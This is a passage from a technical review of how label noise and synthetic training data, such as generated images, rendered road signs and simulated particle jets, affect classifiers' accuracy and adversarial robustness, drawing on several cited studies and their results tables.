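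Paleka and Sanyal show why the type of classifier matters, using data that lie along a horizontal line in a plane. One type confines each wrong label to a single point on the line. Another assigns the wrong label to a T-shaped region, with a stem that touches the line only at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Both fit the training set and are right almost everywhere on the line. But with the T, an attacker can push any point beneath the bar up into it, where it is misclassified. A handful of wrong labels can then make a large share of the inputs vulnerable, whereas with the first type the vulnerable share is only proportional to the attack radius ρ.

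Networks may produce something like the T because their output tends to change more smoothly in regions away from the data, where no training example constrains it. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed for a guarantee grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of hidden units.

Wrong labels may also change which features a network uses. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with 20% to 100% of the labels random. The more labels were random, the less the networks preferred low-frequency features, such as broad shapes, which are harder to disturb with small perturbations than fine detail. The 100% case has little practical relevance, since entirely random labels carry no information about the classes.

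Labels can also be correct but too coarse. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then grouped its predictions into broader classes. This network had lower adversarial error at every perturbation size than one trained directly on the broad classes. A simulator could often supply such detailed labels without extra labeling work.

### Fitting noisy numbers

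*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, using models with more weights than training examples. If an attacker can move an input by a distance of up to α, the expected squared error rises by at least α² times the squared length of the weight vector. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the error on unaltered inputs tends to zero as the training set grows, but unless the noise is very small, fitting noisy targets makes the length of the weight vector grow without limit.

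Hao and Zhang also considered targets without noise, the case closest to a simulator with exact labels. The fitted weight vector is then a projection of the true one, so it can't be longer, and the model stays robust. This argument assumes a linear model, and the networks trained on the concentric spheres were still vulnerable despite exact labels.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that fitting noisy data very closely damages adversarial robustness for every method, including neural networks of any architecture. The proof assumes that the true function is smooth and that the training inputs are spread over the whole input space. With n training examples in d dimensions and perturbations of size r, the damage becomes severe once n·rᵈ reaches about 1, when an attacker can typically reach a training example from a new input. For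 a fixed r, collecting more data therefore makes interpolating methods less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size".

In their simulations with functions of one variable, inputs ranged from −2 to 2 and perturbations were at most 0.1. As the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples, the adversarial error of a method that interpolates the training data rose from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a method that smooths over the noise fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

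Peng and Yang also trained a network on real data to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, while its adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The relative increase was smaller when they used seven input variables.

That fits the theory, in which the critical perturbation size for n training points in d dimensions is about n^(−1/d), which rises with d. Ignoring constant factors, it would be 0.996 for 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, nearly the whole range of a pixel. As with Paleka and Sanyal's theorem, the mechanism is clear, but the bound alone doesn't explain why tiny perturbations fool image classifiers.

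### Random flips and human mistakes

Most of these results concern labels flipped uniformly at random. Paleka and Sanyal compared uniform flips with the worst case, in which an adversary places a fixed number of mislabelled examples wherever they do the most harm. Uniform flips cause at least half as much adversarial risk if the perturbations can be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. With enough examples, random flips land in nearly all the dense regions of the data, where an adversary would put them.

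Human labelling mistakes harmed robustness less than uniform label flips did. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people had labelled each image and the majority decided. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. The researchers trained some networks to fit these labels exactly and others on uniform flips at the same rates. On both datasets, the networks trained on uniform flips were easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

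Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to which images people mislabel. They used a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a network does on an image when that image is missing from its training set. The images that people had mislabelled scored higher than average, which suggests that they were unusual. An unusual image has few correctly labelled images near it, so a wrong label on it makes few of them vulnerable to adversarial attack.

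They also proved that this can happen in a simple case. Half of the inputs lie in a few crowded intervals, and the other half are scattered over many sparse ones. Uniform label flips make a substantial share of all inputs vulnerable. If the same expected number of flips falls only in the sparse intervals, some interpolating classifier has almost no adversarial risk, although training might not produce it.

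The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. People mostly confuse similar classes, whereas a uniform flip labels a cat "truck" as often as "dog". Training the network to fit a cat image labeled "truck" may distort it more than fitting one labeled "dog". A fair test would separately vary which images are mislabeled and which wrong labels they get.

de Vries and Thierens (2023), in *Generating the Ground Truth*, distinguish noise that is completely random, noise that depends on the true class, and noise that depends on the individual example. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses class-dependent noise to imitate human mistakes. It takes a trained classifier and makes the wrong classes it often confuses with the true one more likely as replacements. The weights are exponentials of the entries in a table of confusions, so if those entries are proportions,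 most weights are close to 1 and the noise remains nearly uniform. Even with stronger weights, every image in a class has the same chance of a wrong label, so the method doesn't reproduce people's tendency to mislabel unusual images.

### Labels in synthetic datasets

When a renderer generates each image from its label, the training set has no wrong labels for a network to memorise. If the car's classifier will instead be trained on photographs labelled by people, a simulated experiment omits this source of vulnerability and may overstate robustness. The CIFAR-10 evidence suggests that the effect could be small even when 9% of the labels are wrong, as long as the mistakes are the kind people make.

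Flipping the renderings' labels uniformly at random would tend to exaggerate the problem, because many flips would fall on typical images with many close neighbours. The variety of the renderings also matters, because thousands of nearly identical ones resemble the small dense cube, where one wrong label makes many correct examples vulnerable. But if the renderings are as alike as the least noisy copies of the two MNIST digits, the network may be unable to memorise the wrong labels. Researchers can check this by measuring how many flipped labels the trained network reproduces.

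When a generator doesn't follow its prompts, the harm from the resulting wrong labels depends on which signs are mislabeled as well as on the error rate. Errors mostly on rare signs might do as little harm as human labeling mistakes, but frequent confusion between common speed limits could do much more.

Synthetic data allow researchers to measure the effect of label noise exactly. When they flip 10% of the labels in a real dataset, they add to an unknown number of existing mistakes. For data in tables, de Vries and Thierens train a model on real records and treat its predictions as the truth, so the only wrong labels are those the researchers add. They can also hide some columns, fill them repeatedly with plausible values, and record how often each class results. The results show which records are ambiguous given the remaining columns, and researchers can concentrate the wrong labels there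 instead of spreading them evenly.

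## Image classifiers trained only on generated pictures

Researchers can use a text-to-image model to make a labelled training set from only a list of class names. They can then test the brittleness claim directly by comparing classifiers trained on these pictures with classifiers trained on photographs.

### From class names to training pictures

Most of these experiments use ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and teapot. A program puts a class name into a prompt and sends it to a generator such as Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open text-to-image models. The generator turns random noise into a picture over several dozen steps, guided by the prompt, and the class name becomes the picture's label. Different starting noise gives a different picture, but a class name alone tends to produce similar scenes, so researchers often add a place or a description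 to the prompt.

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared four models trained on generated pictures with nine trained on real ones, and tested all of them on real photographs. The four included a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million pictures, with prompts that gave a class, a broader category and a place, like "chihuahua, toy dog inside kitchen". They also included a ViT-B (a transformer network) trained on 16 million pictures prompted with class names alone, and a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best.

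The remaining model, SynCLR, learned from 600 million generated pictures without class labels. Such self-supervised models need a final layer that converts their internal representation into a class. Singh and colleagues trained that layer on real, labelled ImageNet photographs, so SynCLR's scores reflect training on both generated and real pictures.

### Accuracy under attack and corruption

The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255, or one step of brightness. The corruptions were five types from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark and five from a later benchmark that accounts for scene depth. One of the ten was shot noise, the grain that appears when little light reaches a camera's sensor.

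| Model | Training pictures | Clean | Attacked (20 steps) | Shot noise | Average of ten corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 16.7% | 56.3% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 20.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 5.1% | 29.0% | 25.4% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 6.3% | 44.1% | 45.6% |
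| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 2.0% | 19.9% | 23.5% |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 1.2 million real | 76.7% | 9.1% | 57.1% | 54.3% |
| SynCLR (self-supervised) | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 6.2% | 43.2% | 49.9% |

The ResNet-50 trained on photographs kept 70% of its clean accuracy under shot noise, while the one trained on generated pictures kept only 12%. Under adversarial attack, the first kept 21% and the second 3%.

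Large differences in the models' clean accuracy weaken these comparisons. The ResNet-50 trained on generated pictures starts 37 points lower, and a weak classifier may lose a larger share of its accuracy under stress regardless of its training data. Training recipes may also have differed, since the models came from several research groups and a public library. SynCLR has high clean accuracy and kept 62% of it across the ten corruptions, not far below the 66% kept by the ResNet-50 trained on photographs, but its final layer was trained on photographs. The training method matters too, since MAE, a self-supervised model, scored only 1.3% under attack despite being trained on real photographs.

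A side experiment by Singh and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it includes two CLIP models with the same clean accuracy, 55%. One was trained on 64 million real pictures and the other on 371 million generated pictures. The model trained on generated pictures was more brittle. Under the five corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, it kept 31% of its accuracy, while the model trained on real pictures kept 44%. Under a single-step attack, they kept 4% and 9% respectively.

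On some tests, the models trained on generated pictures did at least as well as those trained on photographs. One test uses images in which an object's shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People go by shape, and the models trained on generated pictures tended to do so more than those trained on photographs. CLIP trained on generated pictures had the strongest preference for shape of all thirteen models. Earlier research had linked this preference to robustness against corruptions, but here it did not come with greater robustness. Changing an object's background or placing it in an unusual setting hurt both kinds of model about equally. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of the models trained on generated pictures were also well calibrated, meaning that their confidence roughly matched how often they were right.

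### Natural noise as an explanation

Singh and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on photographs learn to handle noise, blur and other common faults because photographs already contain them, whereas generated pictures are too clean. Their measurements only partly support this explanation.

There is mixed evidence that missing camera noise is the main cause. If it were, the models trained on generated pictures should fall furthest behind under shot noise, as the ResNet-50 did. But for the ViT-B, shot noise produced the smallest shortfall of the five corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. The ViT-B trained on generated pictures kept 57% of its clean accuracy under shot noise, against 75% for the one trained on photographs. Under snow, which is part of the scene rather than a camera fault, the shares were 36% and 60%.

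Prompt wording also made a large difference. A ViT-B trained on 16 million pictures prompted by class name kept 42% of its accuracy under the five corruptions. One trained on the same number of pictures from 80 templates, such as "high-quality photo of" a class, kept 54%. The ViT-B trained on photographs kept 65%, so rewording the prompts closed about half of the gap. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied pictures. Some of it could also come from noise in the pictures, if certain wordings make the generator produce rougher ones.

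A direct test would be to add realistic camera noise to the generated pictures and retrain the classifier. Singh and colleagues didn't try this. Ford and colleagues found that adding noise to photographs moderately improved robustness to attacks, which suggests that noise would help somewhat with generated pictures too.

### Newer generators and worse training sets

Singh and colleagues' models learned from early generators. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem shrinks as generated pictures become more realistic, using 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They requested 500 pictures from each generator for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000 pictures. They measured clean accuracy, so their results concern the sim-to-real gap and not brittleness.

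The same network trained on 100,000 real photographs reached 73.0% accuracy on real test photographs. The table lists accuracy for six of the 13 generators, both on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator.

| Generator | Released | Real test photographs | Generated test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
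| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is uneven, but the oldest of the 13 generators gave the best training set and Qwen-Image, one of the newest, gave the worst. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same trend when they trained networks to locate or outline objects. Faster "turbo" versions, which produce a picture in four steps, also gave poor training sets. A classifier trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL Turbo was 99.2% accurate on generated test pictures and 10.3% accurate on photographs.

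The high scores on generated pictures show that the classifiers learned something from their training sets. Wrong labels don't seem to explain the low scores on photographs, because a classifier trained on photographs recognised most of the generated pictures. The newer generators also follow prompts more closely by standard measures, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that, with class names as prompts, the generators that followed them best tended to give the worst training sets. Given the prompt "goldfish", a newer generator tends to produce a sharp, centred goldfish in front of a plain or blurred background. A classifier can easily tell 200 classes of such pictures apart without learning to find a goldfish in a cluttered photograph.

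### Texture, fine detail and variety

To find what causes the gap between training on real pictures and training on generated ones, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from both sets. If the generators got that kind of information wrong, removing it should narrow the gap.

One test isolated structure by converting each picture to a depth map, an estimate of how far away each point is, which removes colour and texture but keeps the shapes. Another isolated texture by using a classifier that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape. The gap was much narrower for depth maps than for patches, and also narrower than for complete pictures. Generated textures therefore seem to hinder learning more than generated shapes do.

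A second pair of tests separated low frequencies, such as smooth changes in brightness, from high frequencies, such as edges and fine grain. The generated pictures were close to the photographs in low frequencies but differed much more in high frequencies.

Part of the loss of fine detail arises because many of these generators produce a compressed code, which a decoder then expands into a picture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through this compression and decoding, then trained classifiers on the results. With the compression from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6% for a classifier restricted to high frequencies, but only from 64.5% to 63.1% for one restricted to low frequencies. This lends some support to Singh and colleagues' explanation, since camera noise is also fine detail. But accuracy on complete pictures fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, far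 too little to account for the 45.5% obtained by training on that generator's own pictures.

Variety seems to matter more. To measure it, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used density and coverage, two measures from earlier research. Both start by converting each picture into a list of numbers, using a trained vision model, so that similar pictures lie close together. Around each real photograph, one then draws a ball that reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. With M generated pictures,

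density = (1 / kM) × the total number of times a generated picture falls inside a ball,

where a picture inside several overlapping balls counts once for each. Coverage is the share of real photographs whose ball contains at least one generated picture.

Suppose every generated image of a goldfish resembles the most typical photographs of goldfish. Each image then falls inside many overlapping balls, so density is high. But the balls around unusual photographs, such as one of a goldfish in a plastic bag, stay empty, so coverage is low. If the generated images look like paintings, they may fall outside nearly all the balls, which would make both measures low.

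Accuracy on photographs rose with coverage and fell with density. Many of the poor training sets had high density, which suggests that their generators had collapsed onto a narrow range of typical pictures. Such pictures can be convincing individually but represent the class badly as a set. Stable Diffusion XL and a few others had low density and low coverage, which suggests a shift in style instead.

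To get more detailed prompts, Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe every real training photograph in two or three sentences. These prompts raised coverage and accuracy, especially for the newer generators, but hardly improved texture. The method also requires the real photographs that generated data are supposed to replace. The tests covered only 200 classes and open generators, so larger training sets or commercial generators might show a different trend.

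### How far generated pictures are from photographs

Odunlami and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfect on synthetic data and fail completely on real inputs that the synthetic data never cover. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much of the real distribution generators leave uncovered. Nobody can measure that exactly, but Odunlami and colleagues point out that the real and synthetic distributions have no overlap if and only if some rule can tell their pictures apart without error.

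Researchers trained a network to distinguish photographs from generated pictures. To make the task hard, they took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, used a model to describe each one, and used four recent generators to recreate them from the descriptions. The network still separated the photographs from the generated pictures almost perfectly. Since it made a few errors and saw only a finite sample, this doesn't prove that the two distributions don't overlap. The cue it used may also be irrelevant to whether an animal is a lion or a bear.

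In a second experiment, Odunlami and colleagues constructed the bad classifier from their theorem by training a network on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. In the most extreme case, it was wrong on at most 0.5% of generated pictures and on 99.25% of photographs. They acknowledge that ordinary training would almost never produce such a network. But if the two kinds of picture overlapped substantially, the contradictory labels should have made it impossible for the network to do so well on one and so badly on the other.

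Ordinary training gives more encouraging results. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated pictures alone. For each generator, networks that made fewer errors on generated pictures also tended to make fewer errors on photographs. With Qwen-Image, error on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variance in error on photographs.

A simpler experiment suggests why a classifier can still work when its synthetic training data don't overlap with the real data. Odunlami and colleagues drew synthetic points from a disk in a plane and gradually moved the disk away from the real points. When they moved it across the boundary between two classes, one class disappeared from the training set and the networks soon did no better than guessing. The typical network stayed well above chance when they moved the disk along the boundary, even after the overlap had vanished,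 because the same line still separated the classes. However, results varied widely from run to run, and with real pictures nobody knows in advance which case applies.

Odunlami and colleagues found the correlation by varying the network while keeping the generator fixed. Adamkiewicz and colleagues varied the generator and kept the network fixed, and they found the highest scores on generated pictures where accuracy on photographs was lowest. These results need not conflict, because a better network does better on both kinds of picture, whereas a narrower training set makes generated pictures easier to classify and photographs harder. A generated test set may therefore help to choose between networks but mislead about which generator to use.

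### Mixing real and generated pictures

In Singh and colleagues' CLIP experiments, a model trained on a random mixture of 371 million real and generated pictures matched one trained on the same number of real pictures. Both had a clean accuracy of 66% and kept 52% of that accuracy under corruptions and 12% under attack. The model trained only on generated pictures kept 31% of its clean accuracy under corruptions and 4% under attack. At 64 million pictures, the mixture did slightly better than real pictures alone, keeping 46% under corruptions compared with 44%.

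The evidence for generated data is stronger in adversarial training, which needs far more examples than ordinary training. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs alone. They labeled the generated pictures with an ordinary classifier, then used the photographs and generated pictures together for adversarial training. With 100 million generated pictures, robust accuracy (the share of test photographs classified correctly under attack) reached 66.10% against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best earlier result without outside data was 57.14%, and a model trained with additional real pictures had reached 65.87%.

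Gowal and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew random pictures from it. Even these pictures, which are little more than coloured blurs, raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points when photographs made up 80% of each training batch. Better generators helped more. For the same network, a million pictures from the diffusion model raised robust accuracy from about 54.4% to 60.7%. The network also did better when trained on those pictures alone than on the 50,000 photographs alone.

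To explain this, Gowal and colleagues gave three conditions under which training a network of unlimited size on generated data would be as good as training it on real data. The classifier that supplies the labels must label every realistic picture correctly. The generator must not produce adversarial examples for that classifier. It must also have some chance of producing pictures in every region where real ones occur. This last condition resembles the coverage requirement of Odunlami and colleagues, and it can hold even if most generated pictures are useless. A network of limited size lacks the capacity to learn from so many useless pictures, so the generator's quality matters in practice.

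In practice, the conditions do not have to be fully met. When the labelling classifier was only 74% accurate, the largest network still reached a robust accuracy of 59.8%, above the previous record.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the generator with a newer diffusion model and changed little else in the method. Robust accuracy rose to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and to 42.67% on CIFAR-100, where the previous best without outside data was 34.64%. Here a better generator gave a better training set, the opposite of what Adamkiewicz and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the two kinds of generator are trained for different purposes. Wang and colleagues' generator was trained to imitate the CIFAR training photographs, so improving it brings its output closer to the test photographs. A commercial-style text-to-image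 model is trained to make attractive pictures that fit a prompt, and it can improve at that while its output moves away from the photographs in ImageNet.

The generator's own training data matters too. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% with one trained on the much larger ImageNet. Much of that larger gain probably came from the real photographs the generator had learned from. On the full ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points.

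### Robust classifiers that never trained on a photograph

All of these records used some photographs in training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially on generated pictures alone. On real test photographs, it reached a clean accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.7%, which beat the previous record. Their best model, trained on one photograph for every seven generated pictures, reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

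Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier only on generated pictures, and it was more robust to attacks than its predecessors. This is the clearest evidence against a general claim that clean synthetic data make classifiers brittle. However, the generator had learned from CIFAR-10, so the classifier had indirect access to photographs much like those in the test. The study also did not test common corruptions, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

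To measure the effect of picture quality, they trained networks of eight sizes on the output of seven generator settings. Some of the settings deliberately used too few steps and gave poor pictures. They rated quality by FID, a standard measure of the distance between the statistics of real and generated pictures, for which lower is better. A simple formula then predicted the loss of a network with N parameters after training on D pictures:

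L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E′ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Worse pictures raise B′, so each additional picture helps less, and they also raise E′, which adding more pictures cannot reduce. The estimated E′ was 0.56 for pictures with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect pictures.

Even with perfect pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. To see whether the attacks themselves set this limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test photographs that fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Assuming people would recognise every photograph that the model got right, average human accuracy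 would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. Without the invalid images, the best model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all of whom worked on the study.

### Road signs learned from 43 drawings

A classifier can learn to recognize road signs without photographs or realistic pictures. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* starts with one plain drawing of each of the 43 classes in the German road-sign benchmark. Its classifier reached 95.9% accuracy on the real test photographs, compared with 98.8% for people.

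The method is designed to stop the classifier from relying on the background. A program draws a sign in a random pose and pastes it over a background. It then perturbs the picture slightly to make it harder to classify, as in adversarial training, and trains the network on the result. For the next example, it usually uses the finished picture as the background and pastes a different sign on top. Any feature in the old picture that the network has just learned to associate with the old sign now appears with a new label, so the network has to unlearn the association.

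The perturbations and the reused backgrounds each improved the result. Plain training with random backgrounds scored 72.0% on the photographs. Adding only the perturbations raised this to 86.4%, adding only the reused backgrounds raised it to 87.3%, and the full method reached 95.9%. Another research group had trained a classifier on 100,000 rendered signs with realistic backgrounds and reached 79.2%. Unrealistic but varied pictures can therefore be better training data than realistic ones, at least for flat objects with a fixed design.

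A theorem supports the focus on backgrounds. For two classes, let K be the average bias that backgrounds introduce into a classifier's answers. If the classifier does better than chance on every object, its expected error lies between K/2 and K. Developers can estimate K without labels by checking how much the answers change when only the background changes.

The researchers also compared their classifier with one of the same design trained on the benchmark's photographs, which scored 98% on the real test set. They attacked only the background of each picture. The accuracy of the classifier trained on photographs fell quickly as the attack grew stronger and eventually reached zero, while the one trained on drawings remained much more accurate. However, the attacked pictures were drawings, not photographs. The classifier trained on photographs was already less accurate on them before any attack,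 and the other had been trained on similar backgrounds.

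## Particle jets and galaxies: classifiers trained on physics simulations

Particle physicists usually train their classifiers on simulated data because nobody can check the label of a real spray of particles from a collider by looking at it, as a person can with a photograph of a road sign. To find out how much a classifier depends on its simulator, they test it on data from a second simulator and measure its error rates on real collisions whose contents they can infer from other evidence.

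### Jets and their labels

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at nearly the speed of light. The collisions often produce fast quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons. Neither can exist alone, so each quickly turns into a narrow spray of other particles, called a jet. The detector records the particles in the jet but not the quark or gluon that started it. Physicists use classifiers called taggers to infer a jet's origin.

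In *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025), the ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the LHC's large detectors, explains that gluon jets tend to be wider than quark jets and to contain more particles with less energy each. These properties overlap, so nobody can be certain whether a particular real jet is a quark jet or a gluon jet. A simulator records every step that led to a jet, and ATLAS uses this record to label each simulated jet by the most energetic quark or gluon associated with it.

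Two widely used simulators, Pythia and Herwig, start from the same theory of quarks and gluons but approximate it differently. Both first simulate a shower, in which a fast quark or gluon gives off gluons that may also radiate or split. Pythia generates these emissions in order of their sideways momentum, while Herwig usually orders them by angle. The simulators then turn the resulting quarks and gluons into particles that a detector could record. Pythia treats the force between two separating quarks as a stretched string that breaks into pieces. Herwig usually groups neighbouring quarks and gluons into clusters, which then decay.

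Physicists have tuned both programs to real measurements, but considerable differences remain. ATLAS cites measurements of the branching inside jets in which various simulators and the real data differed by more than 50%.

If a tagger trained on jets simulated with Pythia does worse on jets simulated with Herwig, it may have overfitted to Pythia. At most one simulator can be right where they differ, so the tagger may also do worse on real jets. But this comparison can't detect an error that both simulators share.

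### The trade-off between accuracy and resilience

Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, ran this test on many taggers. The two tasks were separating quark jets from gluon jets and separating jets started by top quarks from ordinary ones. For each task they used a million jets of each class from each simulator, all in a narrow momentum range and with no detector simulation. They trained every tagger on Pythia jets, giving it only the momentum and direction of each particle.

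They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a tagger scores a random quark jet higher than a random gluon jet or, in the other task, a random top jet higher than a random ordinary jet. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They measured resilience as the percentage difference between a tagger's AUC on Pythia jets and its AUC on Herwig jets, so a smaller difference means more resilience.

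The simplest taggers used a single quantity chosen by physicists, such as the number of particles in the jet. Others were ordinary neural networks with two to ten hidden layers. Particle-flow networks convert each particle into a list of numbers, add up the lists and classify the total. Energy-flow networks do the same but weight each particle by its share of the jet's momentum, which limits the influence of particles with little momentum. The most complex tagger, the Particle Transformer, also compares the particles with one another.

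More complex taggers generally had higher AUC but lower resilience. Gambhir and colleagues drew a Pareto frontier through the taggers that no other tagger beat on both measures. The Particle Transformer had high AUC but low resilience, while energy-flow networks and the simple physical quantities were more resilient. For quark and gluon jets, counting particles did better than seemed possible from the energy-flow networks alone. For top jets, many taggers had nearly the same AUC but very different resilience, so the added complexity of some taggers reduced their resilience with little or no gain in AUC.

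Resilience has to be read together with accuracy, because a tagger that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 on both simulators and so is perfectly resilient. AUC can also fall without any flaw in the tagger. If quark and gluon jets are more alike in Herwig than in Pythia, even the best possible tagger for Herwig jets will have a lower AUC than the best possible tagger for Pythia jets.

Gambhir and colleagues tried to beat the frontier with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the scores of a large "teacher" instead of the true labels. They hoped the student would gain accuracy while keeping the resilience of a simple network. Their teacher was a large particle-flow network, and the students were ordinary and energy-flow networks of many sizes.

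As a baseline, they averaged the teacher's scores, in different proportions, with those of an identical small network trained on the true labels. Two representative students did better than any of these averages, gaining more in AUC than they lost in resilience. But the improvement was smaller for students that started near the frontier, and none surpassed it. Penalties on large weights, meant to keep the students from copying the teacher too closely, made no significant difference.

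### Estimating the share of quark jets

Physicists often need to know what fraction of the jets in a sample are quark jets, rather than which ones. Gambhir and colleagues used the task of estimating this fraction to study how low resilience affects a measurement.

Let p_q(x) and p_g(x) be the probabilities that a quark jet and a gluon jet look like x, and let κ be the share of quark jets. A well-trained tagger's score reveals the ratio r(x) = p_q(x)/p_g(x). The best estimate of κ is the value that maximises the sum, over all jets in the sample, of

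log(κ·r(x) + 1 − κ).

The ratio r comes from Pythia. If Herwig's quark jets have features more typical of Pythia's gluon jets, r will be too low for them, and so will the estimate of κ.

To correct for this, Gambhir and colleagues trained additional networks to tell Pythia jets from Herwig jets. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of both gives a jet a 75% chance of coming from Herwig. Jets like it are three times as common in Herwig as in Pythia, so a Pythia jet of this kind should get a weight of three. With the right weights, one simulator's jets become statistically equivalent to the other's.

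They compared a large and a small particle-flow network, both on the frontier, and repeated each estimate with ten newly trained networks. The table gives the average estimates and their standard errors.

| Network | True quark share | Pythia jets | Herwig jets | Herwig jets, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.50 | 0.490 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.007 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.50 | 0.504 ± 0.013 | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
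| Large | 0.25 | 0.253 ± 0.005 | 0.125 ± 0.005 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.258 ± 0.013 | 0.157 ± 0.014 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

Both networks did well on Pythia jets and badly on uncalibrated Herwig jets. The small network's error was about a fifth smaller than the large one's when the true share was 0.50, and about a quarter smaller when it was 0.25, but neither network's estimate would be usable.

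Gambhir and colleagues describe the small network as unbiased after calibration, because its estimates lie within two standard errors of the truth, and the large one as biased. When the true share is 0.50, the small network's estimate is off by 0.022 (1.3 standard errors) and the large network's by 0.029 (4.8 standard errors). This contrast is mostly due to the small network's larger standard error, since swapping the two standard errors would reverse which network passes the test.

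The case with a true share of 0.25 is better evidence for resilience. Here the large network's estimate is off by 0.055 and the small network's by 0.018. The large network would still fail if its standard error were the same as the small network's.

Still, the small network's pass depends on the number of runs. Forty runs instead of ten would roughly halve the standard errors, and if the averages stayed the same, the small network would then fail in both cases. The standard errors also leave out any uncertainty in the calibration weights. Because each calibrating network had the same architecture as the tagger it corrected, some of the large network's remaining error could come from its calibration.

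### Complex taggers that kept their advantage

Results from the ATLAS Collaboration suggest that added complexity doesn't always make a tagger more dependent on its simulator. The collaboration's *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2026) describes GN2, which identifies jets containing a bottom quark (b-jets). Particles containing a bottom quark typically travel a few millimetres to a few centimetres before they decay, so some of the tracks in a b-jet start away from the collision point.

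GN2's predecessor, DL1d, uses a neural network to combine 44 quantities, many of them calculated by specialised algorithms. GN2 is a transformer with about 2.3 million parameters that works directly on up to 40 particle tracks. It was also trained to predict which process produced each track and which tracks began at the same point. In simulation, when both taggers correctly identify 70% of b-jets, GN2 mislabels charm-quark jets as b-jets less than a third as often as DL1d.

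ATLAS had trained both taggers on events from Pythia and a companion program called Powheg. To measure how much the taggers depended on the choice of simulator, ATLAS divided the share of jets each tagger accepts in another simulation by the share it accepts in the original one. A ratio of 1 means changing the simulator made no difference. ATLAS tried two alternatives, one that replaced Pythia's shower with Herwig's and one that replaced both Pythia and Powheg with another simulator, Sherpa.

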